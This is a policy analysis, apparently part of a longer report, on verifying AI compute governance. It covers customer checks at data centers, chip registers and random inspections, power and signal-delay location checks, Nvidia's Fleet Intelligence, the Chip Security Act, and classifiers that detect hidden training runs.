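In new contracts, the data center operator could ban resale, which would lose it business, or require resellers to name any customer renting more than, say, 500 chips, along with the customer's ultimate parent company. Resellers will resist naming customers because the operator could then approach those customers directly. They could instead give the names to a public authority and show the operator only a receipt. This seems the best option, though it needs an authority that can check the information. Malaysia, for example, would have little power over a Singapore reseller except by ordering the operator to cut it off.

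### Landlords and confidentiality clauses

A colocation landlord is one step further from the customers renting the compute, because the accounts and usage logs belong to its tenant. It can ask the tenant for a customer list, but the tenant may have promised those customers confidentiality.

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry didn't yet have details from data center operators about their customers based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and confidentiality agreements bound most of them. He thought the government should first set up a secure reporting channel, so that authorities could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

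Confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. If operators' contracts include this exception, a Malaysian statute would let them share customer information, while a request from a chip seller or a foreign government might not. The ministry has said it will collect customer information on an ongoing basis under its planned disclosure rules. The separate data center bill isn't due in parliament until 2027, but operators that need a US license under the November rule have until about mid-February to get one.

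### Nvidia's 49% cap

Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some know-your-customer (KYC) information and to limit their Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

The evidence for the cap is weaker than that statement suggests. It comes from a *Financial Times* report based on five people with knowledge of the matter, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Sales staff and regional teams reportedly passed the instruction on by word of mouth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* adds that the instruction applies worldwide but only to new contracts.

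What the cap measures is also unclear. Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of services, while TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes it as a share of revenue. The two shares differ if Chinese customers pay higher prices than other customers.

Such a cap forces operators to classify every customer by nationality, and the result depends on whether they use the customer's billing address or its ultimate parent. If the Malaysian operator rents 3,500 of its 8,000 chips to openly Chinese companies, their share is 44%. Counting the Thai company's 1,000 chips as Chinese raises the share to 56%. The operator therefore has a reason to classify that customer as Thai, especially since a Singapore provider told the *Financial Times* that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

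The cap also does little to limit the absolute amount of compute. At the Malaysian site, 49% would be 3,920 H100s, or about 62 million TPP, five times the US threshold. A larger site could rent out more. The cap may make operators less dependent on Chinese customers, but it can't replace checking each customer.

### What banks' experience suggests

Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim take these figures from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. The figures include much more than the cost of identifying customers.

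The benefits of this spending are harder to establish. Egan and Heim don't estimate how much crime KYC prevents or how much money it recovers, so their case for copying the banks rests on the system's design rather than on proof that it is worth the expense. Counting banks' reports to the government wouldn't provide that proof either. American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, presumably because more banks complied and not because their customers committed more crimes.

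That episode is probably the most useful lesson for data centers, because their operators also earn money from the customers they are supposed to report. If there are no penalties for failing to report, operators will keep their files in order but report few customers. Egan and Heim also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, which makes sense because a few engineers at a data center may know who really uses a cluster.

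US banks have to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Because this threshold is widely known, people began breaking up their payments to stay below it, a practice known as structuring, which Congress eventually made a crime. A compute standard should likewise prohibit customers from deliberately splitting their orders among providers.

The international pressure used against money laundering could in principle also be applied to compute. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common rules against it and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. Customers from those countries then face extra checks elsewhere. Compute has no equivalent, and Egan and Heim propose creating one.

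In other respects, compute providers are less able than banks to detect and stop misuse. A bank can see the amount of a payment and where it goes, whereas a cloud operator sees chip-hours but usually not what the chips produce. Cutting off a customer also doesn't recover a model it has already trained. But a bank may have millions of customers, while a site with 8,000 chips can have at most ten customers with more than 12 million TPP each. Checking ten companies thoroughly is affordable, even if it takes lawyers weeks.

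### Privacy and competition

*Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, by the US digital-rights group CDT, objects that the 2024 proposal would make providers collect and keep too much personal data. It says the rule would affect Americans too, because providers would have to ask them for documents to show they aren't foreign. It also argues that the AI training reports would disclose customer details that the US Stored Communications Act protects unless the government has a subpoena or other legal process, and that the rule might conflict with EU data protection law.

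Egan and Heim would check only very large customers, using billing data that providers already have. That would largely solve the problem of volume, but a report on even one large customer can still break the statute, and their own list includes owners' home addresses and birth dates. Congress could explicitly authorize the reports, and a standard could require the provider to delete personal documents after verifying them. Any inspection of the data that customers store or process would also raise constitutional questions.

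The industry objects to the proposal's cost and doubts its effectiveness. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the proposal overbroad and found little support for the claim that it would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank in Washington, doubted that the proposal would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who worked through valid accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* said that bad actors could also use American front men or fake American identities, and raised concerns about US providers' position in the global market.

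These arguments are strong against checking everyone who rents a small server, but weaker against checking customers who rent large clusters, because someone with a fake name and an American internet address won't get through a negotiation over tens of millions of dollars. A well-funded shell company might, so checking who owns the customer matters more than verifying the customer's identity.

The worry about competition is harder to dismiss. If only American providers check who their customers are, customers who dislike the checks will go elsewhere, and Egan and Heim accept that this could erode the US lead over time. They want other countries to adopt similar checks, if necessary under the threat of losing access to American chips.

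Comparing customer lists to catch splitting also raises a competition law problem, because the providers are competitors exchanging commercial information. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance, and note that US authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of cyber threat information. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Because it only finds matches, it would miss the Shenzhen group renting through a Thai subsidiary at one provider and a Vietnamese one at another, unless both providers had recorded the ultimate parent.

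## Counting chips and confirming where they are

Checks on customers are of little use if the chips have been moved elsewhere. In 2026, US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme used false paperwork and dummy server shells, and the real machines moved on after the inspections. A standard therefore needs a way to confirm how many chips a site has, whether they are real and whether they are still there. An authority can use registers of serial numbers, physical inspections, power readings and the time a chip takes to respond to a message.

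### Registers and customs records

A chip register has one entry for each chip, with its serial number, model, TPP, owner, server and approved address. The manufacturer would create the entry when it ships the chip, and later owners would report each time they sold, moved, repaired or scrapped it. The authority could then compare the register with customs records. If the manufacturer shipped 8,000 H100s to the hypothetical Malaysian site but customs recorded only 900 eight-chip servers, 800 chips either went elsewhere or came in under another description.

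The comparison is rough because customs declarations generally describe goods by quantity, value and product category, and don't list the chips inside a server separately. A standard could require importers to attach a list of serial numbers. Even then, some mismatches would be innocent, for example when a broken chip goes back to the factory and its replacement has a new number. A false match is a more serious error, and it would occur if a smuggler declared the chips on import and then sent them abroad without a declaration, because the two records would still agree.

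Registers are better at tracing chips that have already been found. Bloomberg reported that a data center in Shanghai had Nvidia hardware from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's records could identify the first buyer, but an authority would also want to know who moved the servers afterwards, and when.

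Different parties also hold the seller's list and the import records. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, so his government apparently lacks the seller's list it needs for the comparison. The simplest solution is for manufacturers to file serial numbers with the host government when they ship the chips.

### Random inspections

An inspector can check the register by drawing serial numbers from it at random and asking to see those chips. The numbers have to come from the register because picking chips from the racks would not reveal any that are missing.

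Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. The probability that the first chip on the inspector's list is present is 9,900/10,000. If it is, the probability for the second is 9,899/9,999, and so on. The probability that all *n* chips in the sample are present is therefore:

(9,900 / 10,000) × (9,899 / 9,999) × … × ((9,901 − *n*) / (10,001 − *n*))

For *n* = 294 this comes to just under 5%, which gives the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The same calculation for other numbers of missing chips gives:

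| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends mainly on how small a loss the inspector wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 1% of the chips are missing from a site with 100,000, the inspector needs a sample of 298. If it takes five minutes to find and check a chip, one person needs about three working days to check 294 chips and more than five weeks to check 2,588.

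Drafters should therefore first decide what size of loss matters. If 758 of the Malaysian site's 8,000 H100s were missing, just enough to exceed the US remote-access threshold, a sample of about 30 would very probably reveal the loss. Repeated visits help detect smaller losses. A sample of 294 has only a 26% chance of detecting a loss of 10 chips, but four such visits in a year raise the chance to 70% if the inspector draws a new sample each time.

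These figures assume that the inspector picks chips individually. Opening fewer servers and checking all eight chips in each would save time, but it is less likely to reveal a loss if smugglers take whole servers, as they are likely to do. If 13 of 1,250 servers are gone, an inspector who checks every chip in 37 servers sees 296 chips but has only a 32% chance of noticing. Reaching 95% takes about 260 servers. A random sample of 294 individual chips does about as well because it is spread over roughly that many servers.

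Operators could use dummy servers to fool an inspector who only counts boxes. The inspector needs to switch the machine on and either authenticate the chip or have it run a calculation that a dummy couldn't. Operators could also borrow chips from another site for the day, so inspectors should give little notice and, where one company runs several sites, visit them at the same time.

An inspector who finds a chip missing has reason to ask for its repair papers and, if there aren't any, to count every chip. A missing chip doesn't prove smuggling, since it may be at a repair shop.

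### Power readings

A meter covers the whole site all day, which no inspector can do. Unfortunately, the number of chips doesn't follow from the reading. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, an article on Malaysia's planned disclosure law, gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and that of a B200 as 1,000 watts. If the chips at a site draw 7 megawatts, there could be

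10,000 H100s × 700 watts = 7 megawatts

or

7,000 B200s × 1,000 watts = 7 megawatts.

The H100s would total about 158 million TPP. The B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, would total about 252 million, or 60% more, using the same amount of electricity.

The utility's meter also measures power that doesn't go to the chips. In an H100 server, the eight chips account for 5.6 of the 10.2 kilowatts, and the rest goes to parts such as ordinary processors, memory and fans. Cooling uses additional power. Engineers describe this overhead by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Chips also draw less than their rated power when they are idle or waiting for data.

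Suppose the meter at the Malaysian site shows 12 megawatts. The number of H100s that would explain the reading depends heavily on the PUE and on how hard the servers are working. The values below are only illustrative:

| | Servers draw 100% of their maximum | Servers draw 60% of their maximum |
|---|---|---|
| PUE of 1.2 | 7,800 chips | 13,100 chips |
| PUE of 1.5 | 6,300 chips | 10,500 chips |

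If someone removed 800 of the 8,000 chips, the reading would drop by about a tenth, which is well within this uncertainty. A sudden drop from the site's own past readings would be more informative, though it could also mean that a large customer's contract had ended. An operator who wanted to hide the loss could run old servers in place of the missing chips.

Tom's Hardware adds that chips may be installed long after they are imported, and concludes that reliable verification requires physical inventories or a way to track individual processors. Ansari notes that infrared imaging from a distance can supplement power data in finding large undeclared sites, since data centers give off a lot of heat.

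### What signal delay can prove

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A server in a known place, called a landmark, can send a message to a chip and time the reply. Because the signal has to travel both ways, the formula is:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 kilometers per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds thus means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that area includes all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Indonesia, but not China, whose nearest province, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away.

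The same reply would be useless for a data center in Hanoi, which is about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border. That site would need a nearby landmark and a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds.

The formula gives the chip's maximum distance, not its position. Any delay makes the chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. The formula also assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fiber, while radio signals and laser signals between satellites travel faster, at close to 300 kilometers per millisecond. A cautious authority would use that speed, which raises the maximum from 1,000 kilometers to 1,500.

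All this is worthless if the operator can choose who answers. Suppose the chips have gone to Shanghai, and the operator has left a cheap computer in Johor to reply to the landmark. The replies would arrive quickly and show only where the cheap computer is. To prevent this, the manufacturer can put a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and record the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature. The check then works as follows:

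1. The landmark sends a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the public key to check that this particular chip signed this particular number.

The computer in Johor can't produce the signature because it doesn't have the key, and it can't prepare one in advance because it doesn't yet have the number. It could forward the number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, but the round trip would add about 38 milliseconds.

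Someone who extracts the key from the chip can still cheat, because the computer in Johor could then sign without the chip. Signing time is another weakness. If a chip normally needs 30 milliseconds to sign, the landmark has to subtract them, or every chip will look 3,000 kilometers farther away than it is. An attacker who can sign in 10 milliseconds could then use the other 20 to make a chip look 2,000 kilometers closer than it is. A standard should therefore require signing to be fast and to take a predictable amount of time.

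Network routing makes the results less precise for honest operators. Cables don't run in straight lines, and internet traffic often passes through a distant exchange because of commercial agreements between networks. For example, a chip may be 300 kilometers from the landmark while its signal travels through 900 kilometers of cable. The round trip takes 9 milliseconds, and if routers and firewalls add another 3, the test shows only that the chip is within 1,200 kilometers of the landmark. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the random delay but not the delay from the detour. Placing landmarks close to the data centers helps more. With several landmarks in different directions, the chip must be in the area where the circles around them overlap.

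A smuggled chip can also stay offline. The method can show that a chip is where it should be, but when no reply comes, the chip may be in Shanghai, broken or unplugged. The rule has to specify what happens next. One option is to give the operator a week to get the chip to reply or to show it to an inspector.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's software for monitoring large numbers of its chips. When Nvidia first described it in December 2025, it was an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to keep their chips running well. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

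Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but Nvidia later reportedly required companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official Nvidia cloud partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neocloud providers (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said that it covered over 100,000 data center chips.

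The 100,000 chips are fewer than three times the number in the Malaysian cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance. Nvidia didn't say how many of them are outside the United States. Its announcement gave no starting date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

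Nvidia explained how the tool works in a May 2026 technical post. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads data such as temperature, power use and errors and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, but it can't change the server's settings. It also collects measurements of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The chip signs these measurements with its own key, and another Nvidia service compares them with the values the company recorded when it built the firmware. These checks run daily or on demand, and each results in a pass or a fail.

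Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its own identity or state. Passing the check is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware responded that day. An empty server shell would fail, and so would an ordinary computer set up to imitate a B200.

How the tool establishes location is much less clear. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes how operators can group their machines into "compute zones" by data center, state or country. Under Nvidia's setup instructions, the operator passes the zone to the agent when enrolling a machine, so the label is the operator's own claim. A server moved from Johor to Shanghai could presumably keep its Johor label unless some other signal revealed the move. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate location from chip data and network delay, and its article *Nvidia announces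 expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* calls the result approximate. Neither the May post nor the November announcement explains the method or gives a margin of error.

The Malaysian site also couldn't use the software's attestation feature, which works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software would run on the site's 8,000 H100s and could report their temperature, but it couldn't supply a signed proof of their identity.

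If BIS is to rely on Nvidia's tool, the data should go to someone other than the customer operating it. Nvidia says the customer verifies its own chips for the audit, so the company under suspicion would be operating the tool. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

Nvidia cites no independent test of the location function. A laboratory could easily design one. It could put a few dozen chips in places it keeps secret from Nvidia, hire a team to disguise where some of them are, and publish how often the tool gave the wrong country. Until someone does this, buyers and regulators have to take the tool's accuracy on trust. Nvidia doesn't rely on software alone and says it will continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

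### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require this kind of checking for chips that leave the United States. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible at the time, allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

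The committee's definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the approved site. The Commerce Department would decide which of them is enough, so the bill could lead to anything from signed location checks to a yearly visit. Summaries often describe the bill more narrowly, as a tracking mandate. The Standard, which carried a Reuters report, wrote that chipmakers would have to track the location of advanced processors and notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

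Rehman, who admits having no legal background, objects to the word "periodic" because operators who can predict inspections can prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. This criticism seems right, but the department could address it without a change to the bill by ordering random visits in its own rules. Rehman also complains that an earlier version had shorter deadlines.

The wording may leave another gap. The duty applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so chips already abroad might not need a mechanism until they next move or change hands. The Malaysian site's H100s could then stay outside the system for the rest of their working lives. A smuggler who moved them would break the rule, but the chips would have no mechanism to reveal it.

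The bill's chances of becoming law have improved a lot. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Eastland's anonymous sources said that the bill had changed little and that the whole package could come out within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package. If it becomes law this month with the one-year deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

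### Security, trust and cost

In August 2025, Nvidia rejected building remote kill switches into exported chips, arguing that they would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a good argument against kill switches, because an attacker who gained control of one could turn off a hospital's computers or a whole data center. It is a weaker argument against location checks, which only require a chip to sign a number. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't disable chips, and the company has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects.

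Even without a kill switch, a central service that records where every cluster is and how busy its chips are would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Checking location alone takes far less data than Fleet Intelligence collects, and regulators could require a version that leaves out power use, utilization and errors.

Foreign governments worry instead that American hardware will send information to Washington. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator said it was questioning Nvidia about whether the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, could reveal its location or be shut down remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Customers in friendly countries may have similar doubts. To address them, the host government could run the landmarks and pass on only a yes or no for each chip. Nvidia would have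 to publish the method and the public keys. The United States would also have to trust the host government, which it may not want to do where it suspects officials of tolerating smuggling. Having each government run its own set of landmarks would avoid this problem at modest cost.

Outsiders also have reason to distrust the manufacturer's word. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had counted all of its chips at Megaspeed, which is under investigation for suspected diversion and denies wrongdoing. Nvidia may have done so, but it sold the chips and has an interest in the result, and a regulator can't verify the count from Huang's statement alone.

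The software is free, so most of the burden is delay and paperwork. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia. He complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance under the US remote-access rules, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval. Regulators could make this trade explicit by granting licenses faster to sites whose chips reply reliably and visiting the others more often.

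According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia will find it hard to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible now that it requires its own customers to use a tracking tool. The objection that tracking is untested still holds until someone publishes a test.

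## Establishing what the compute is used for

An operator that knows its customer, or an inspector who has found every chip, may still not know whether the chips are training a model or answering questions. Export controls mostly don't need this information, because the US threshold is based on the capacity a customer can access, but a safety rule for large training runs does. The possible evidence ranges from bills, which the operator already has, to the customer's code and data, which it normally never sees. The table lists the types of evidence, starting with the least intrusive.

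| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and chip-hours | The most compute the customer could have used | What the chips did |
| Power and network patterns | Whether the work looks like training, and roughly how busy the chips were | Which model it was, or how much training it had before |
| The developer's declaration | What the developer claims, including about work done elsewhere | Whether the claim is true |
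| Signed hardware records | That certain chips ran a certain program, and for how long | Whether the program is harmless |
| Access to code and data | The model's design, its training data and probably its purpose | What the customer does on other machines |

### What 2,000 chips can do in 60 days

If a customer at the hypothetical Malaysian site rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, the bill gives the operator enough to calculate the maximum compute:

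2,000 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At full utilization, the chips would perform almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's training threshold. At 40% utilization, they would perform only about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. The bill is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the customer crossed the threshold.

Crossing the compute threshold with 16-bit numbers would take about 98% utilization for two months, which is hardly realistic. Heim and colleagues assume 34% in one of their examples. But computing with 8-bit numbers is twice as fast, so 49% utilization would be enough over the same period.

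Measuring the operations that the chips actually performed would narrow the estimate of how much compute a customer used. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, calculated from the bill, from an empirical one, based on readings such as the chips' performance counters. Both are upper limits on the compute used to train any one model, since the customer may have trained several models or used some of the time for inference.

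Suppose the counters show 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all of it used to train one model. That is below the threshold, but the EU counts a model's cumulative training compute. If the customer started with a model that had already used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The authority therefore needs to know how many operations went into the model both during the rental and before it, and the operator's records don't include the earlier operations.

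### How a classifier recognizes training

Large training runs should be fairly easy to recognize if nobody disguises them. Heim and colleagues expect them to keep thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of data exchange between the chips and little outside traffic. A chatbot, by contrast, exchanges data with its users all day, and its load rises and falls with their activity. Several commercial providers told the researchers that they already collect data on these patterns to improve their services.

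Training and inference also differ within a single chip. During training, the chip runs data through the model, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. Inference involves only the first step. The second step takes about twice as many calculations as the first, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference. The third step mostly moves data in and out of memory, which makes the chip's power draw dip briefly.

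A classifier is a program that learns these differences from labeled examples. Researchers run jobs whose type they know, cut the readings into windows of a few seconds, and calculate features for each window, such as the average power or how regularly it fluctuates. In the experiments below, the classifier is usually a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree predicts the type of job in a window, and the most common prediction becomes the result.

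In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Their classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. The study covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200.

It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. If that rate held for whole jobs, an operator that checked 1,000 jobs, five of them hidden training runs, would probably catch all five but also wrongly flag about 30 others. Operators should therefore ask the customer about a flagged job before reporting it to the government.

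### When the customer has something to hide

None of the experiments involved real customers trying to deceive a provider. The researchers designed the disguises themselves, though this let them test many. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. They invented disguises, retrained the classifier on them and invented new ones, producing 20 families of disguises over five rounds.

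The classifier caught every disguise it had seen in training. In a more realistic test, which left one family of disguises out of the training data, it still caught that family 92% of the time on average. But in the last round, when the evader had studied the inner workings of the previous classifier, detection of unseen disguises fell to between 43% and 87%.

Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because training a large model takes many chips. However, the largest test used eight chips, and the runs lasted less than three minutes on average. The listed categories of training also don't include reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, so it may be harder to classify even when nobody is trying to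 disguise it.

The results also depend on the operator reporting its measurements honestly. A customer that only rents the chips can't easily change what the operator measures, but a dishonest operator could send the regulator false numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) examines ways to detect a chip's activity from its timing and memory behavior without relying on trusted firmware. These signs are statistical, and they are better at showing that a chip is busy than at identifying what it is running.

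An inspector could instead bring a measuring device. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier reached 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on.

The researchers then tried four disguises. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth, which mixed a light form of training with inference, only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule that checks for the dip during the weight update raised this to at least 98%. But they added the rule because this disguise had been hard to catch, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well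 the method would catch a new one.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Scher and Thiergart (2025) had speculated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a 20% slowdown might be enough to make training look like inference, and that the actors they worried about could tolerate it. If Gargiulo and Kulp's figures carried over to the 2,000-chip job, it would take 83 to 195 days instead of 60. A rich developer could pay for the extra chip-hours, but they would appear on its bill.

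Measuring the whole building's power use would be less work than putting a probe on every server. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for this but, for lack of real measurements, tests it on data from a mathematical model. In the modelled case, one job dominates the building's power use. Detection would be harder at a site like the Malaysian one, which has several customers of similar size.

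### Checking a declaration

A declaration takes little effort, and it may be the only source of information about what happened outside the data center, such as how much compute went into the starting model. A standard form could ask for the number of chips in the largest run, the number format, the total FLOP and the origin of the starting model. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers compare declarations with the classifier's results and investigate when the two disagree. The authority can also punish a developer for lying on the form, even if no other violation can be proved.

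*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different way to check a declaration. Its monitor learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags everything else, so nobody has to guess in advance how someone might disguise training.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 and a very small language model. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, 8,000 chips would produce about 900 false alarms an hour. Combining the readings of all the chips in a job would presumably help, though Kimpson didn't test this.

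The more serious weakness is that an inspector has to record honest work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. In one test, adding 18 five-second windows of training to 340 windows of honest work reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, without causing any false alarms. Testing the monitor with a known training job wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it still detected undisguised training.

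Inspectors would therefore need to control what runs on the chips during recording. This may be practical for a chatbot that runs the same model for months, but much less so at a site where renters change their work every day.

Power recordings can be at least as intrusive as a declaration. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of AI models and even their weights. One reading per second reveals far less than millions of readings per second from a fast probe. A standard that allows fast probes should require the device to report only its final result and delete the raw recording.

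### Confidential computing and signed records

Confidential computing lets customers process data in a protected part of a processor that the data center's operator can't read. The customer first requests an attestation of the processor's hardware and software. If both are as expected, the customer releases the key to its encrypted code and data, and the processor decrypts them only inside the protected area. The operator still knows how many chips the customer rents and how much power they draw.

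Confidential computing is already commercially available. The H100 and server processors from AMD and Intel support it, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it to their cloud customers, as Lu (2025) describes in *Compute Monitoring*.

The same technology could give a regulator facts about a job without revealing the rest. For the 2,000-chip rental, a useful signed record would contain:

- the number of operations that the chips performed, and in which number format
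- a fingerprint of the program that ran
- fingerprints of the model at the start and at the end

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the number, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. If the starting model's fingerprint matches the final fingerprint in an earlier record, the authority can add together the compute used in the two runs. In the example, it would find the earlier 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and know that the model had crossed the threshold. If there is no earlier record, the authority at least knows to ask the developer about the starting model.

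Records like these are still a proposal. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use, and one method for proving which data a developer had trained on required the developer to share sensitive data with the inspector. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how protected hardware could help with detailed verification.

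There is also no trustworthy count of operations. The H100 has counters for this, but Ansari points out that they are for debugging and that firmware can access them, which makes them a weak defense against a dishonest operator. Alternatives include a separate processor in a tamper-proof case that monitors everything going in and out of the AI chip, or thousands of small metering circuits built into the chip itself. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. The 8,000 H100s in Malaysia will probably be obsolete by then.

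Protected counters would not be enough on their own. Rahman and Tajdari also want the hardware to sign the readings, with a safeguard against replaying old ones, and to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Even then, a fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so either an auditor has to read the program or the customer has to use one that an auditor has already approved.

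### Constitutional limits on access

Reading the customer's code and data would make much of this unnecessary. Lu argues that a US law forcing providers to give the government that access could violate the Constitution in two ways.

Her first argument rests on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally restrict a company that examines its customers' files for its own business reasons. But if a law makes the company search data it would otherwise leave alone, courts may treat it as an agent of the government. The amendment also protects customers only if they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu thinks customers who encrypt their data can claim one, and she cites recent Supreme Court decisions about mobile phones in support. Their claim is much weaker for information they give a company in the ordinary course of business, such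 as the phone numbers they dial. She puts usage logs and the amount of compute purchased in this category.

Lu's second argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The government may require companies to report uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. The date and size of a training run should qualify. Whether a model could help hackers is a matter of judgment, so courts might review a requirement to report on that more strictly. Lu also argues that writing software is a form of speech, and that a provider forced to write a decryption tool would have to contradict its own promises of privacy.

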